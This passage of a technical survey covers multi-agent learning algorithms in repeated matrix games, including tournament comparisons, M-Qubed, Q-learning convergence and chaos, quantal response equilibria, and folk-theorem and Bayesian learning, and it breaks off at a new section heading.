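When players randomise, their action frequencies fluctuate even if their strategies are constant, so researchers need a statistical test to decide whether play has settled. Pearson's chi-squared test handles rare actions badly, and Fisher's exact test took too much computation on the larger games, so Zawadzki and colleagues used a simple threshold instead. They split the 10,000 recorded rounds into halves and called a run stable if no action's frequency differed by more than 0.02 between the halves. They chose this threshold by balancing the numbers of false positives and false negatives in the cases where Fisher's test was practical.

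Two of the algorithms never change their strategies, so all their self-play runs should have passed the stability test. Of determined's runs, 99.5 per cent passed, but only 92.0 per cent of the random player's did. Chance alone can produce errors of this size. If a player tosses a fair coin in every round, the difference between its frequencies of heads in two blocks of 5,000 rounds has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it exceeds 0.02 about one time in twenty.

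Most runs were stable by this test. GIGA-WoLF was the least stable algorithm, with 87.0 per cent of its runs passing. Matches between fictitious play and meta were always stable, but 10.3 per cent of those between AWESOME and meta were not, perhaps because both algorithms change their behaviour abruptly.

Reaching an equilibrium was less common. The algorithms AWESOME and determined, which both compute equilibria before play begins, ended at a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in 54.3 and 53.1 per cent of their runs, respectively. Convergence was also easier than it might have been, because 58.5 per cent of the sampled games had only one equilibrium.

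AWESOME nearly always reached equilibrium in self-play, as its theorem predicts, but it earned less than it did against other algorithms. This is because the theorem allows the players to start from any equilibrium, and Zawadzki and colleagues used the first one their solver found. In many games, another equilibrium would have paid both players more, so choosing a different one might improve AWESOME's results considerably.

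The test compares action frequencies in the two halves of a window of play, so it cannot distinguish a settled mixed strategy from a fast cycle. The matching pennies players who best-respond to each other's last move would pass it, because their four-round cycle produces the same frequencies in both halves.

Slower cycles can fail the test even when the average strategies are close to equilibrium. In the rock-paper-scissors example, fictitious play repeats each action for about 600 rounds at a time by the end of a 100,000-round match. The frequency of paper is 0.37 in the first half of the recorded window and 0.28 in the second, so the test classifies play as unstable. Yet the average strategies over the whole match have an exploitability gap of only about 0.004.

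A strategy that changes very slowly can look stable. With the step sizes the tournament used for GIGA-WoLF, a plain gradient learner with exact gradients would travel only about three quarters of the way around the equilibrium of matching pennies in 100,000 rounds. If it circled at a distance of 0.1, its strategy would shift by at most about 0.015 between the two halves of the window, which is below the threshold. Only a longer run or a proof could show whether such a player was converging, circling or moving away.

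Average results from sampled games also do not rule out bad cases. If one game in a thousand has an unusual property, a random sample of 600 has a 55 per cent chance of including no such game.

### How the ranking changes with time and opponents

Bouzy and Métivier (2010), in *Multi-agent Learning Experiments on Repeated Matrix Games*, reached a very different ranking. Their twelve players met on random three-by-three games with payoffs between −9 and 9, and in the first experiment they played each game for up to three million rounds. AWESOME, RV, minimax-Q and GIGA did not take part, because an earlier version of Zawadzki's study had placed them behind Q-learning. The newcomers included three rules that need to see only their own rewards:

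- UCB, a bandit algorithm, plays the action with the highest average reward after adding a bonus for actions that it has rarely tried.
- Exp3, another bandit algorithm, randomises in a way that limits its regret even if an adversary chooses the rewards.
- S repeats its action as long as the reward meets an aspiration level, which it adjusts over time, and otherwise picks an action at random.

After 100 rounds, fictitious play and two other regret-based rules ranked highest. UCB ranked first after 10,000 rounds, M-Qubed after 300,000, and UCB again after a million. Many rankings changed after round 1,000. Bouzy and Métivier point out that an earlier tournament, which had ranked fictitious play first, lasted only a few hundred rounds per game.

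Part of this instability comes from weak opponents, because an algorithm can rise in the table by exploiting a player that no sensible person would use. Bouzy and Métivier therefore removed the last-placed player, deleted everyone's earnings against it, recalculated the ranking, and repeated this until one player remained. With elimination, most positions were stable from about 30,000 rounds onwards, though the players' strategies could still have been changing.

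The next experiments used elimination and 100,000 rounds per game. They covered general-sum games, cooperative games with a shared payoff, and competitive (zero-sum) games. The table shows the final positions of eight of the twelve players.

| Algorithm | General-sum | Cooperative | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Qubed | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| S | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| UCB | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Fictitious play | 4 | 8 | 5 |
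| Follow the leader | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Exp3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Q-learning | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Minimax | 10 | 11 | 3 |

Exp3 won both special classes but came only sixth in general-sum games, and Bouzy and Métivier could not explain why. Small differences in rank mean little, however. In cooperative games, the average payoffs of the top eight players ranged only from 7.31 to 7.39. Follow the leader finished fourth and fictitious play eighth, although the two rules are equivalent apart from details such as how they handle ties.

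Q-learning, the winner in 2008, ranked near the bottom in all three columns. The opponents and games were different, but so was the version of Q-learning, which gave new rewards less and less weight as play went on. Bouzy and Métivier then fixed the weight of each new reward at 1 per cent, so that older rewards gradually lost influence, and added separate estimates for each combination of actions in the previous round. This version came first in a tournament with a million rounds per game, ahead of M-Qubed. Each study's results for Q-learning therefore apply only to the version it tested.

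### M-Qubed

*Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) describes M-Qubed in detail. Players using the algorithm know their own payoffs and see everyone's actions, but don't know the other players' payoffs. M-Qubed is a form of Q-learning with three additions.

An M-Qubed player learns a separate value for each action after each combination of actions in the previous round. It can therefore learn that defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma leads to lower rewards later. All values start at the highest level the game could allow and fall with experience, so the player keeps trying promising actions until it has good evidence against them. This helps two copies find cooperative outcomes that look risky at first.

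The third addition protects against losses. The player tracks how far its total payoff has fallen below what the maximin strategy would guarantee. As this shortfall approaches a fixed cap, the player relies more on a cautious rule, and once the shortfall reaches the cap, the player uses the maximin strategy forever. Crandall and Goodrich prove that the player's average payoff is at least the maximin payoff in the limit, whatever the opponents do. The proof also bounds the expected total loss. In their experiments on two-by-two games with payoffs between 0 and 1, the cap was between 200 and 400, so the average shortfall after 100,000 rounds is at most about 0.004 per round.

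In self-play, M-Qubed's target is the Nash bargaining solution, a compromise that maximises the product of the players' gains over their maximin payoffs. The algorithm is not designed to find a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma its target is mutual cooperation, which is not one. In simulations, two M-Qubed players came close to the bargaining payoff in nine of ten selected games.

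Crandall and Goodrich entered M-Qubed in a tournament with sixteen other algorithms. They excluded algorithms that need to know other players' payoffs, which ruled out AWESOME. Each match lasted 300,000 rounds, and they repeated every tournament 50 times. Across twelve well-known games, M-Qubed had the highest average payoff, 0.616, ahead of a simpler reinforcement learner called Sarsa with 0.600. M-Qubed did badly in games that reward stubbornness. In a coordination game where each player prefers a different equilibrium, it came eleventh, and fictitious play came first.

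They also ran evolutionary tournaments, in which an algorithm's share of a population grows if it earns more than average. M-Qubed won the ordinary tournament on random constant-sum games (zero-sum games with shifted payoffs) by exploiting weak opponents. In the evolutionary version its share grew at first, but the weak algorithms died out, and its share then shrank to almost nothing after about 1,000 generations. M-Qubed lost a small amount in every match against GIGA and GIGA-WoLF before its protection took effect. The limit on this loss rises with the number of actions, from at most 400 with two actions per player to as much as 6,250 with five. Even 6,250 is only about 0.02 per round over 300,000 rounds, but the loss was enough to decide the outcome once only strong players remained.

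### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies use better methods but address narrower questions. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of computing equilibria on 1,000 random games for each combination of player count (three or more) and action count. It measures how far the result is from equilibrium rather than how much the players earn. It computes confidence intervals by resampling whole games, because successive rounds of the same game are not independent. It leaves out two-player zero-sum games because linear programming solves them exactly.

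*Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) reports head-to-head matches between bandit algorithms, using only symmetric zero-sum games so that neither the row nor the column player has an advantage. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) studies repeated pricing with the same construction as Zawadzki's game between algorithms, and evaluates the strategies in round 80.

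*Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (2026) reports a small tournament, with 1,000 rounds per match, in which an algorithm's earnings depended on its opponent. In a first-price auction, multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm, earned 0.24 per round against a random bidder but only 0.07 against a copy of itself. Two random bidders earned 0.16 each, because neither learned to outbid the other.

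When algorithms beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, an algorithm's average score depends heavily on how many of each are in the tournament. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this with AlphaRank, which models a population that keeps switching to better-performing algorithms and ranks each algorithm by how often the population uses it in the long run. The games in that study include poker and Hearts rather than repeated matrix games.

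This neither overturns nor confirms the older rankings. Their general findings, such as the strong effect of opponents and match length, are more likely to carry over to new settings than the order of the algorithms.

### Whether Nash equilibrium is the right goal

All three tournaments ranked algorithms mainly by payoff, whereas the limit proofs are about reaching equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm's minimum requirements include convergence in self-play, but Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, argue that it isn't well motivated to define a learning rule and then check whether it converges to an equilibrium of the stage game. Whether convergence matters, in their view, depends on the purpose of the research, and they distinguish five purposes:

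- computing equilibria or other properties of a game
- describing how people or other natural agents learn
- finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with one another
- designing agents that work together as a team
- designing an agent that earns as much as possible for itself

Convergence has no value of its own for the last purpose. A learner also influences what its opponent learns, so an action that looks bad in the current round may lead to higher payoffs later, as it did for the row player in Schipper's game. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2007) illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma against Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action. In the paper's version of the game, a player who always defects soon earns 1 per round, while one who always cooperates earns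 3. But defection is the best response to every fixed strategy, so an algorithm that treats its opponent as fixed will defect.

Powers and colleagues also object that one of the usual requirements applies only when all opponents settle on fixed strategies and the other only in self-play, so neither gives any protection if a single opponent does something else. They add that both requirements concern only behavior in the limit.

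*New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Powers and Shoham, 2004) had proposed requirements on payoffs instead. Against a chosen class of opponents, the algorithm should earn nearly as much as a best response would. Against anyone else, it should earn at least roughly its maximin payoff, and in self-play its payoff should be close to optimal. It should also reach these payoffs quickly. No algorithm can do well against all possible opponents, so every learning algorithm involves a choice of which opponents to do well against, and the first condition makes that choice explicit.

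They designed meta to meet these requirements against opponents with fixed strategies, and reported that it outperformed earlier algorithms almost universally. In the 2008 tournament, however, Q-learning and RV both earned significantly more than meta, which got less than its maximin payoff in 32 per cent of runs against fictitious play. The two studies' results may differ partly because Zawadzki and colleagues followed the published description of meta, which measures distances between strategies differently from the original program. But a payoff guarantee against one class of opponents does not rule out poor results against others.

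The economists Fudenberg and Levine (2007) partly agreed with the criticism in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*. They write that a learning rule should first be a plausible approximation of how someone behaves, and that convergence to equilibrium should not be the main reason for studying it. But they see the theory's central purpose as predicting when play will look like an equilibrium, so convergence remains an important question.

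They add that the argument about influencing opponents depends on how players are matched. When the same two players meet in every round, each has a reason to shape the other's behaviour. In a large population whose members meet at random, a player is unlikely to meet the same opponent again soon, so maximising the current payoff is close to optimal.

Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, argues that game theory is too narrow a frame. In robot soccer, for example, 22 players make rapid decisions with incomplete information, and there is little hope of identifying any equilibrium. Stone also argues that single-agent methods may be useful as a first attempt when there are several learners, and disputes the suggestion that there is no reason to expect them to work. Q-learning's results in the 2008 tournament support that view.

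Sandholm (2007), in *Perspectives on multiagent learning*, notes that direct algorithms often compute equilibria more efficiently than learning does, and that learning is most useful when the rules of the game are unknown or no direct algorithm exists.

The tournament data partly support both sides. In the 2008 study, every algorithm tended to earn more in runs that ended closer to an equilibrium of the stage game. The clearest exception was the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name an amount, both receive roughly the lower one, and whoever named it gets a bonus. Undercutting leads to an equilibrium that is one of the worst outcomes for both players, and the algorithms earned more the further they stayed from it.

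## Independent Q-learning: when play settles, cycles or turns chaotic

The tournaments measured how much Q-learning earns. Whether its play settles depends mainly on how much the players explore. In the version that theorists usually study, each player runs Q-learning using only its own rewards, so the rule is radically uncoupled.

### The softmax rule

Let Qᵢ be a player's estimate of the value of action i. After playing i and receiving a reward r, the player updates that estimate with a step size α:

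Qᵢ ← (1 − α)Qᵢ + αr.

It then chooses its next action at random, playing action i with probability

xᵢ = exp(Qᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Qⱼ/τ).

This formula is called softmax, and τ is the temperature, or exploration rate. Suppose the estimates for heads and tails are 0.6 and −0.6. At τ = 1, the player shows heads 77 per cent of the time. At τ = 0.1, it shows tails about six times in a million rounds.

### From rounds to continuous time

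Most theorems about this rule concern a continuous-time version. Suppose a player could update every estimate in every round, using the action's expected payoff rᵢ against the opponents' current strategies instead of a single reward. By the softmax formula, ln xᵢ equals Qᵢ/τ plus a term that is the same for all actions. One update therefore changes ln xᵢ by (α/τ)(rᵢ − Qᵢ), again up to a common term, and we can write τ ln xᵢ in place of Qᵢ. If α shrinks to zero and τ/α rounds count as one unit of time, the result is

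(1/xᵢ) dxᵢ/dt = (rᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼrⱼ) − τ(ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ).

The first bracket is the replicator equation, under which actions that earn more than average become more likely. The second is the exploration term, which raises the probability of rare actions and so pulls the strategy towards uniform play. Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, derived an equation of this form for players who forget old rewards at a fixed rate, assuming that they play many rounds between changes of strategy.

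That assumption removes the noise, which can be large. Against an opponent who tosses a fair coin in matching pennies, heads and tails both have an expected payoff of 0. But with α = 0.1, each estimate fluctuates around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.23. If one estimate is 0.23 above the other and τ = 0.1, the player chooses the action with the higher estimate 91 per cent of the time. The real rule also updates only the estimate for the action just played, so estimates for rarely played actions change slowly, and play can follow a different path from the equation's.

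The limit also hides the effect of step size. In continuous time, two Q-learners in matching pennies approach the equilibrium at any positive temperature. In rounds, even with exact expected payoffs, they approach it only if

α < 2τ²/(1 + τ²).

At τ = 0.1, play near the equilibrium spirals outward unless the step size is below 0.02. Large steps can produce chaos in very small games. A smooth flow needs at least three dimensions for chaos, but *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time* (2011) reports chaos in a round-by-round replicator equation with only two actions. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) also reports chaos in games where players choose among routes that slow down as more players use them. If players do not discount the past, play goes through repeated period doublings and becomes chaotic as they respond more sharply to payoffs. If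 they discount the past at a rate of 0.25, chaos starts only when they respond much more sharply.

### Rest points are not Nash equilibria

In the continuous-time equation, play rests when every estimate equals the action's expected payoff. Each player's strategy then satisfies

xᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ),

where the payoffs rᵢ depend on the other players' strategies. A combination of strategies with this property is a quantal response equilibrium, a concept that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995 to describe players who make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. Softmax gives every action a positive probability, so a player goes on using actions it has good reason to think are inferior. As τ goes to zero, quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

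A short argument limits the error. The entropy of a strategy, H(x) = −Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ, is 0 for a pure strategy and ln m for uniform play over m actions. The softmax strategy is the one that maximises expected payoff plus τH(x). So if x is a player's strategy at a rest point and y is any other strategy,

Σ yᵢrᵢ − Σ xᵢrᵢ ≤ τ(H(x) − H(y)) ≤ τ ln m.

The left side is what the player would gain by switching to y. With τ = 0.1 and three actions, no player can gain more than about 0.11 by switching, so the rest point is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.11. This bound is loose, because a softmax player with three actions can lose at most about 0.046 at this temperature.

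The version of matching pennies in which the row player wins 3 for matching on heads illustrates the size of the error.

| τ | Row player shows heads | Column player shows heads | Most that either player can gain | Bound τ ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Nash equilibrium) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 6.93 |

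In ordinary matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, uniform play is both the Nash equilibrium and the quantal response equilibrium at every temperature, so exploration does not move the resting point away from Nash. Simulations of these games can show whether Q-learning settles, but not how far exploration shifts the resting point in other games.

### How much exploration is enough

Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, give a condition under which the continuous-time version converges in any finite game. Let δ be the most that one opponent can change the payoff of any of a player's actions by switching its own action. With N players, play converges to a unique quantal response equilibrium from any starting point if everyone's temperature satisfies

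τ > δ(N − 1).

The proof treats the entropy term τH(x) as part of each player's payoff. Opponents' strategy changes can push a player away from equilibrium with strength at most δ(N − 1), while the entropy term pulls the player back with strength τ. When τ exceeds δ(N − 1), the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equilibrium falls along every path.

The guarantee is asymptotic and requires high temperatures. In rock-paper-scissors, δ is 2, so τ must exceed 2. At τ = 2, a player facing an opponent who always plays rock would choose paper only about half the time. The bound τ ln m is then about 2.2, which is useless because no player in this game can gain more than 2 by changing strategy.

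The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Hussain and colleagues show that any positive temperature τ is enough in a class of games that includes all two-player zero-sum games and zero-sum games on networks. In these games, a player can choose τ according to the accuracy it wants.

In the coordination game with payoffs of 10, exploration has a more obvious drawback, because enough of it to make the outcome predictable also roughly halves the payoff. At τ = 1 there are rest points close to both pure equilibria, where the players get almost 10, but which one they reach depends on where they start. The theorem requires τ > 10, though a direct calculation shows that the rest point is already unique at τ = 5. It is the mixed equilibrium, which gives each player only 5 on average.

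Hussain and colleagues found a similar loss of payoff in simulations. In three-player versions of matching pennies and Shapley's game, raising the temperature stopped the cycling and lowered total payoff. In 35 random games with five or seven players and five actions per player, total payoff fell on average as the temperature rose, though not in every game. They also prove that cycling need not reduce total payoff in games made up of two-player interactions. If the players' average regret vanishes and their average strategies approach an equilibrium, their long-run total payoff is at least as high as in that equilibrium, though an individual player may do worse.

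Less exploration also slows learning. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, with exact expected payoffs and the best fixed step size, players need about 460 rounds to cut their distance from equilibrium tenfold at temperature τ = 0.1, and about 46,000 at τ = 0.01. Lowering the temperature tenfold therefore cuts the error bound tenfold but makes learning a hundred times slower. A later section covers finite-time bounds for such smoothed rules when players see only their own rewards.

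### More players and more links

The condition τ > δ(N − 1) becomes harder to meet as the number of players grows, and earlier work suggests that this reflects the learning dynamics, not only the method of proof. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, analysed a closely related rule on random games with many actions and found that the range of learning parameters for which play settles shrinks to nothing as the number of players goes to infinity.

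In those games everyone's payoff depends on everyone else's action. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, asked what happens when players interact only with their neighbours in a network. Each pair of linked agents plays a two-player game, and an agent's payoff is the sum over its links. If every link carries the same game, with payoff matrices A and B, the continuous-time version converges to a unique quantal response equilibrium when

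τ > ‖A + Bᵀ‖ · ρ.

The first factor measures how far the game is from zero-sum and is 0 for a zero-sum game. The second, ρ, is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, which lies between the average and the largest number of links per agent. The total number of agents therefore affects the condition only through the number of neighbours agents have.

For random networks in which each pair of N agents is linked with probability p, Leonte and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε, ρ is at most

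(N−1)p + √(2(N−1)p(1−p) ln(2N/ε)) + (2/3) ln(2N/ε).

The first term is the average number of links. If p falls as N grows so that this average stays fixed, the other terms grow only slowly.

The experiments varied the number of agents up to 200, the link probability p and the temperature. Each run lasted 4,000 rounds with a step size of 0.1 and exact expected payoffs, and counted as converged if strategies had almost stopped changing over the last 300 rounds. One of the games was a rock-paper-scissors variant that pays 0.5 to one player and −0.3 to the other for a tie. With p = 0.05, play settled at temperatures below 2 even with more than 150 agents, who have about 7.5 links each. With p = 0.75, it could fail to settle with as few as 25 agents, who have about 18 links each. For 150 agents and p = 0.05, the theory requires a temperature of about 4.9 for the bound on ρ to hold in 95 per cent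 of networks, which is more than twice the temperature at which play settled in the experiments.

Leonte and colleagues also divided the agents into communities with different densities of links. In networks of 200 agents, the sparse communities settled at lower temperatures than the dense ones. Letting agents with fewer links explore less might therefore preserve convergence with less loss of accuracy.

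Some of these results require a higher temperature in denser networks, but this need not mean a larger error relative to the payoffs at stake. Each agent's payoff is the sum over its links, so an agent with 18 links has more at stake than one with 7.5. If agents received the average instead, the required temperature would hardly grow with density.

The step size probably affects convergence too. The conflict network game, one of the games in the experiments, is zero-sum on every link once the players' payoffs are rescaled. An earlier theorem by Hussain and colleagues shows that the continuous-time version of Q-learning converges in such games at any positive temperature. The simulations used a step size of 0.1 and did not settle at low temperatures, which suggests that the step size was the cause. The same step size prevents convergence in matching pennies at any temperature below 0.23.

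In the other two games in the experiments, the rock-paper-scissors variant and a network version of Shapley's game, uniform play is both a Nash equilibrium and a rest point at every temperature. These simulations therefore test whether the rest point is stable, not how close it is to a Nash equilibrium.

### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Without the exploration term, learning can be chaotic even in a game with three actions. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer first showed this for a basic two-person game in *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two Person Game* (2002). Their players never forget, which corresponds to τ = 0, and play rock-paper-scissors with a payoff for ties. The game is zero-sum if one player's payoff for a tie is the negative of the other's.

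When ties give both players a payoff of zero, play circles the equilibrium in a regular pattern that never exactly repeats. When ties give one player 0.5 and the other −0.5, some starting points still lead to regular motion, but others lead to chaos, in which paths that start almost together separate exponentially fast.

This chaos is fairly harmless because the time average of the strategies converges to the equilibrium. The strategies themselves stay at a constant Kullback–Leibler divergence from it, so the average iterate converges but the last iterate does not. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* contrasts this with a worse kind of chaos, which arises when players' interests largely coincide and they learn with fixed step sizes. These players can have large regret, and even their average payoffs are below the equilibrium values.

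By Hussain and colleagues' theorem, any positive temperature removes the chaos from continuous-time Q-learning in the zero-sum game. Chaos can persist outside zero-sum games. Sato and Crutchfield gave both players a small forgetting rate of 0.01 and fixed one player's payoff for a tie at 0.5. Play approached a repeating cycle when the other player's tie payoff was 0.025 and became chaotic when it was −0.365. As they varied this second payoff between −1 and 1, they found chaos over a substantial part of the range, though play could reach the equilibrium when the game was nearly zero-sum.

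A simulation like this can refute a claim that a rule always converges, provided the failure persists with smaller steps and higher precision. But it can't predict the long-run path of chaotic play. Researchers measure chaos by the Lyapunov exponent λ, the rate at which small differences grow. A rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows as large as the strategies after about 37/λ units of time, and the computed path then no longer tracks the true one. Averages and estimates of λ are usually more reliable.

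It is also hard to tell permanent chaos from temporary chaos, and only a proof can rule out that play would eventually settle. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, saw play follow a complicated path for a long time and then suddenly collapse to a fixed point. Sato and colleagues found temporary chaos of this kind in rock-paper-scissors when the game wasn't zero-sum.

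### Random games with many actions

Galla and Farmer asked how common such behaviour is. They gave each player 50 actions and drew the payoffs at random, with a chosen correlation Γ between the two players' payoffs in each cell. At Γ = −1 the game is zero-sum, and at Γ = 0 the payoffs are unrelated. Their players follow experience-weighted attraction, a rule economists developed to describe people in laboratory games. In the special case they used, this is the softmax rule with expected payoffs, and the ratio of the rate of forgetting to the sharpness of response corresponds to τ.

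Play settled when the game was close to zero-sum and players forgot quickly, and it cycled or became chaotic when payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. In the chaotic cases, the probability of an action could stay near 1 for a while and then fall as low as 10⁻⁷². Galla and Farmer also used methods from statistical physics to calculate the boundary between the two regimes for infinitely large games, and found that it depends only on Γ and the ratio.

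Simulations agreed well with this boundary. For each value of Γ, the ratio was lowered until more than half of ten random games no longer settled within 15,000 rounds. The paper notes that some of these runs might have settled later. This method locates a boundary but doesn't give the share of games that settle.

Fits to laboratory data suggest a ratio of about 0.03 for people, with wide variation, which could put them in or near the chaotic regime. But those experiments used games with few actions, and Galla and Farmer warn against extrapolating between such games and games with many actions. They also conjecture that some games are inherently unlearnable, meaning that any learning algorithm would end in complicated chaos. Taken literally, this conflicts with the limit proofs for regret testing, which reaches equilibrium in almost every finite game. The conjecture is more plausible if it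 means that no algorithm can learn these games in a reasonable time.

In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) looked for a feature of the payoff table that predicts whether play will settle. They let two players take turns playing the best response to each other's last action. Play then ends either at a pure equilibrium or in a cycle. If a game has n pure equilibria and its cycles contain C of each player's actions, they predict that play will fail to settle in C/(C + n) of runs. For a game with one pure equilibrium and one cycle of two actions per player, the predicted share is 2/3.

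When payoffs are unrelated, the average score follows from counting the possible arrangements of best responses.

| Actions per player | Games with at least one cycle | Games with no pure equilibrium | Predicted share of runs that don't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 24% | 21% | 23% |
| 30 | 84% | 36% | 70% |

The predicted share of runs that settle is therefore 87.5 per cent with two actions per player and 30 per cent with thirty. The score overestimates how often experience-weighted attraction fails to settle in large games, so its actual rate at thirty actions is somewhat higher. Competition also makes cycles more common. With ten actions per player and Γ = −0.7, only 2.7 per cent of games have no cycle.

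Pangallo and colleagues tested the score by simulating six learning rules, including fictitious play, the replicator equation, and experience-weighted attraction with and without noise. They ran the rules on 1,000 random games with twenty actions and unrelated payoffs, using 100 starting points for each game. When they grouped the games by their arrangement of equilibria and cycles, the score explained more than 75 per cent of the variation in how often each rule failed to settle. The fit was better with five actions and worse with fifty.

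The score is less reliable for a single game. The rules often disagreed about which games were learnable, and play that failed to settle was usually chaotic rather than following the best-response cycle. One reason is that a near-best response can lead play out of a cycle. When Pangallo and colleagues replaced every best-response payoff with 1 and all others with 0, the fit became almost perfect for every rule except fictitious play, which can also converge to mixed equilibria.

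They did not check whether the points where play settled were Nash equilibria, because finding all the equilibria of such large games would take too much computation. For the noiseless version of experience-weighted attraction, the entropy bound implies that any rest point is an approximate Nash equilibrium. Their settings are equivalent to τ = 0.04 with twenty actions, so no player at a rest point can gain more than 0.12 by changing strategy, in games whose payoffs have a standard deviation of 1.

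Pangallo and colleagues' conclusion about competitive games appears to contradict Galla and Farmer's finding that zero-sum games are the easiest to learn. Step size could explain much of the difference. Galla and Farmer used small steps. Pangallo and colleagues used a step size of 0.18, and their settings give τ = 0.13 in matching pennies, at which play settles only if the step size is below about 0.03. Fictitious play is another exception to the rule that cycles prevent convergence, since its average strategies converge in every zero-sum game, even those with only cycles. The comparison of all six learning rules could not show this because it used only games with unrelated payoffs.

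With more than two players, the prediction also depends on the order in which they move. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* that if players take turns in a fixed order, the fraction of games in which best responses lead to a pure equilibrium shrinks to zero as the games get larger. If the order is random, best responses reach a pure equilibrium in almost all large games that have one. With two players the order makes little difference, because a player who moves twice in a row has nothing new to respond to.

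## Learners that remember earlier rounds: theory, simulated pricing and market data

The Q-learners in the previous section keep one estimate per action and ignore the opponent's last move. A player that bases its choice on earlier rounds can reward or punish its opponent, which creates equilibria that the stage game lacks.

### Equilibria that only repetition allows

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

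| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only equilibrium of the stage game is mutual defection. Now suppose the game has no fixed last round, and that a payoff one round later is worth δ times as much as the same payoff today. This discount factor is close to 1 for patient players. A grim trigger strategy cooperates until anyone defects and then defects forever. Against it, permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1−δ). Defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1−δ). If we multiply both values by 1−δ, cooperation is at least as good when

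3 ≥ 5(1−δ) + δ,

that is, when δ is at least 1/2. Two sufficiently patient grim trigger players are therefore in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, even though neither plays a best response of the stage game in any round. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium as well.

The folk theorem extends this to other games and payoffs. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff its opponents can hold it to when it responds as well as it can, which is 1 in this game. If the players are patient enough, any weighted average of the cells in the payoff table that gives every player more than its minmax payoff can be achieved in some equilibrium of the repeated game. For example, the players could repeat a three-round cycle in which both cooperate for two rounds and only the row player defects in the third. The row player then earns an average of 3.67 per round and the column player 2.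 The column player accepts this because refusing would bring permanent defection.

Whether learners reached a Nash equilibrium depends on whether we mean the stage game or the repeated game. Steady cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is as far from the stage-game equilibrium as play can be, and it may or may not be an equilibrium of the repeated game. We can't tell from the record of play alone. Two players who cooperate unconditionally produce the same record as two grim trigger players, but either unconditional cooperator could gain by defecting. To tell the cases apart, we have to know what the players would have done after moves that nobody made. A stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, requires the strategies to be in equilibrium after every possible history, including those that never occur.

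### Bayesian learners

A player can learn an opponent's strategy for the whole repeated game by Bayesian updating. The player starts with a prior probability for each strategy the opponent might be using, plays a best response to that belief, and revises the probabilities after every round. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that if the players' beliefs are compatible with the strategies they actually use, their forecasts of play become accurate in the long run. Beliefs are compatible if each prior gives the opponents' true strategies some positive probability, a sufficient condition that economists call a grain of truth. A best response to an accurate forecast is nearly a best response to the opponent, so play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

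Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have a discount factor of 0.9, and each thinks the other is equally likely to use grim trigger or to always defect. Starting with cooperation then gives an expected discounted average payoff of 1.95 per round, compared with 1.20 for starting with defection. Both players therefore use grim trigger, see the other cooperate, conclude that the other is using grim trigger too, and cooperate forever. If each had given grim trigger a probability of less than about 6 per cent, both would have started with defection, concluded that the other always defects, and defected forever. The priors contain a grain of truth in both cases, and the initial beliefs determine which equilibrium the players reach.

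The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. If a player's prior gives the opponent's true strategy probability w, a standard calculation shows that the player's expected forecasting errors, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence and summed over all rounds, total at most ln(1/w). If w is one in a million, the player's forecast of the chance of cooperation is off by 0.1 or more in fewer than 700 rounds on average. But these rounds may come at any time. For example, an opponent who plans to cooperate for a billion rounds and then defect looks the same until then as one who always cooperates.

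### Whether anyone could have such beliefs

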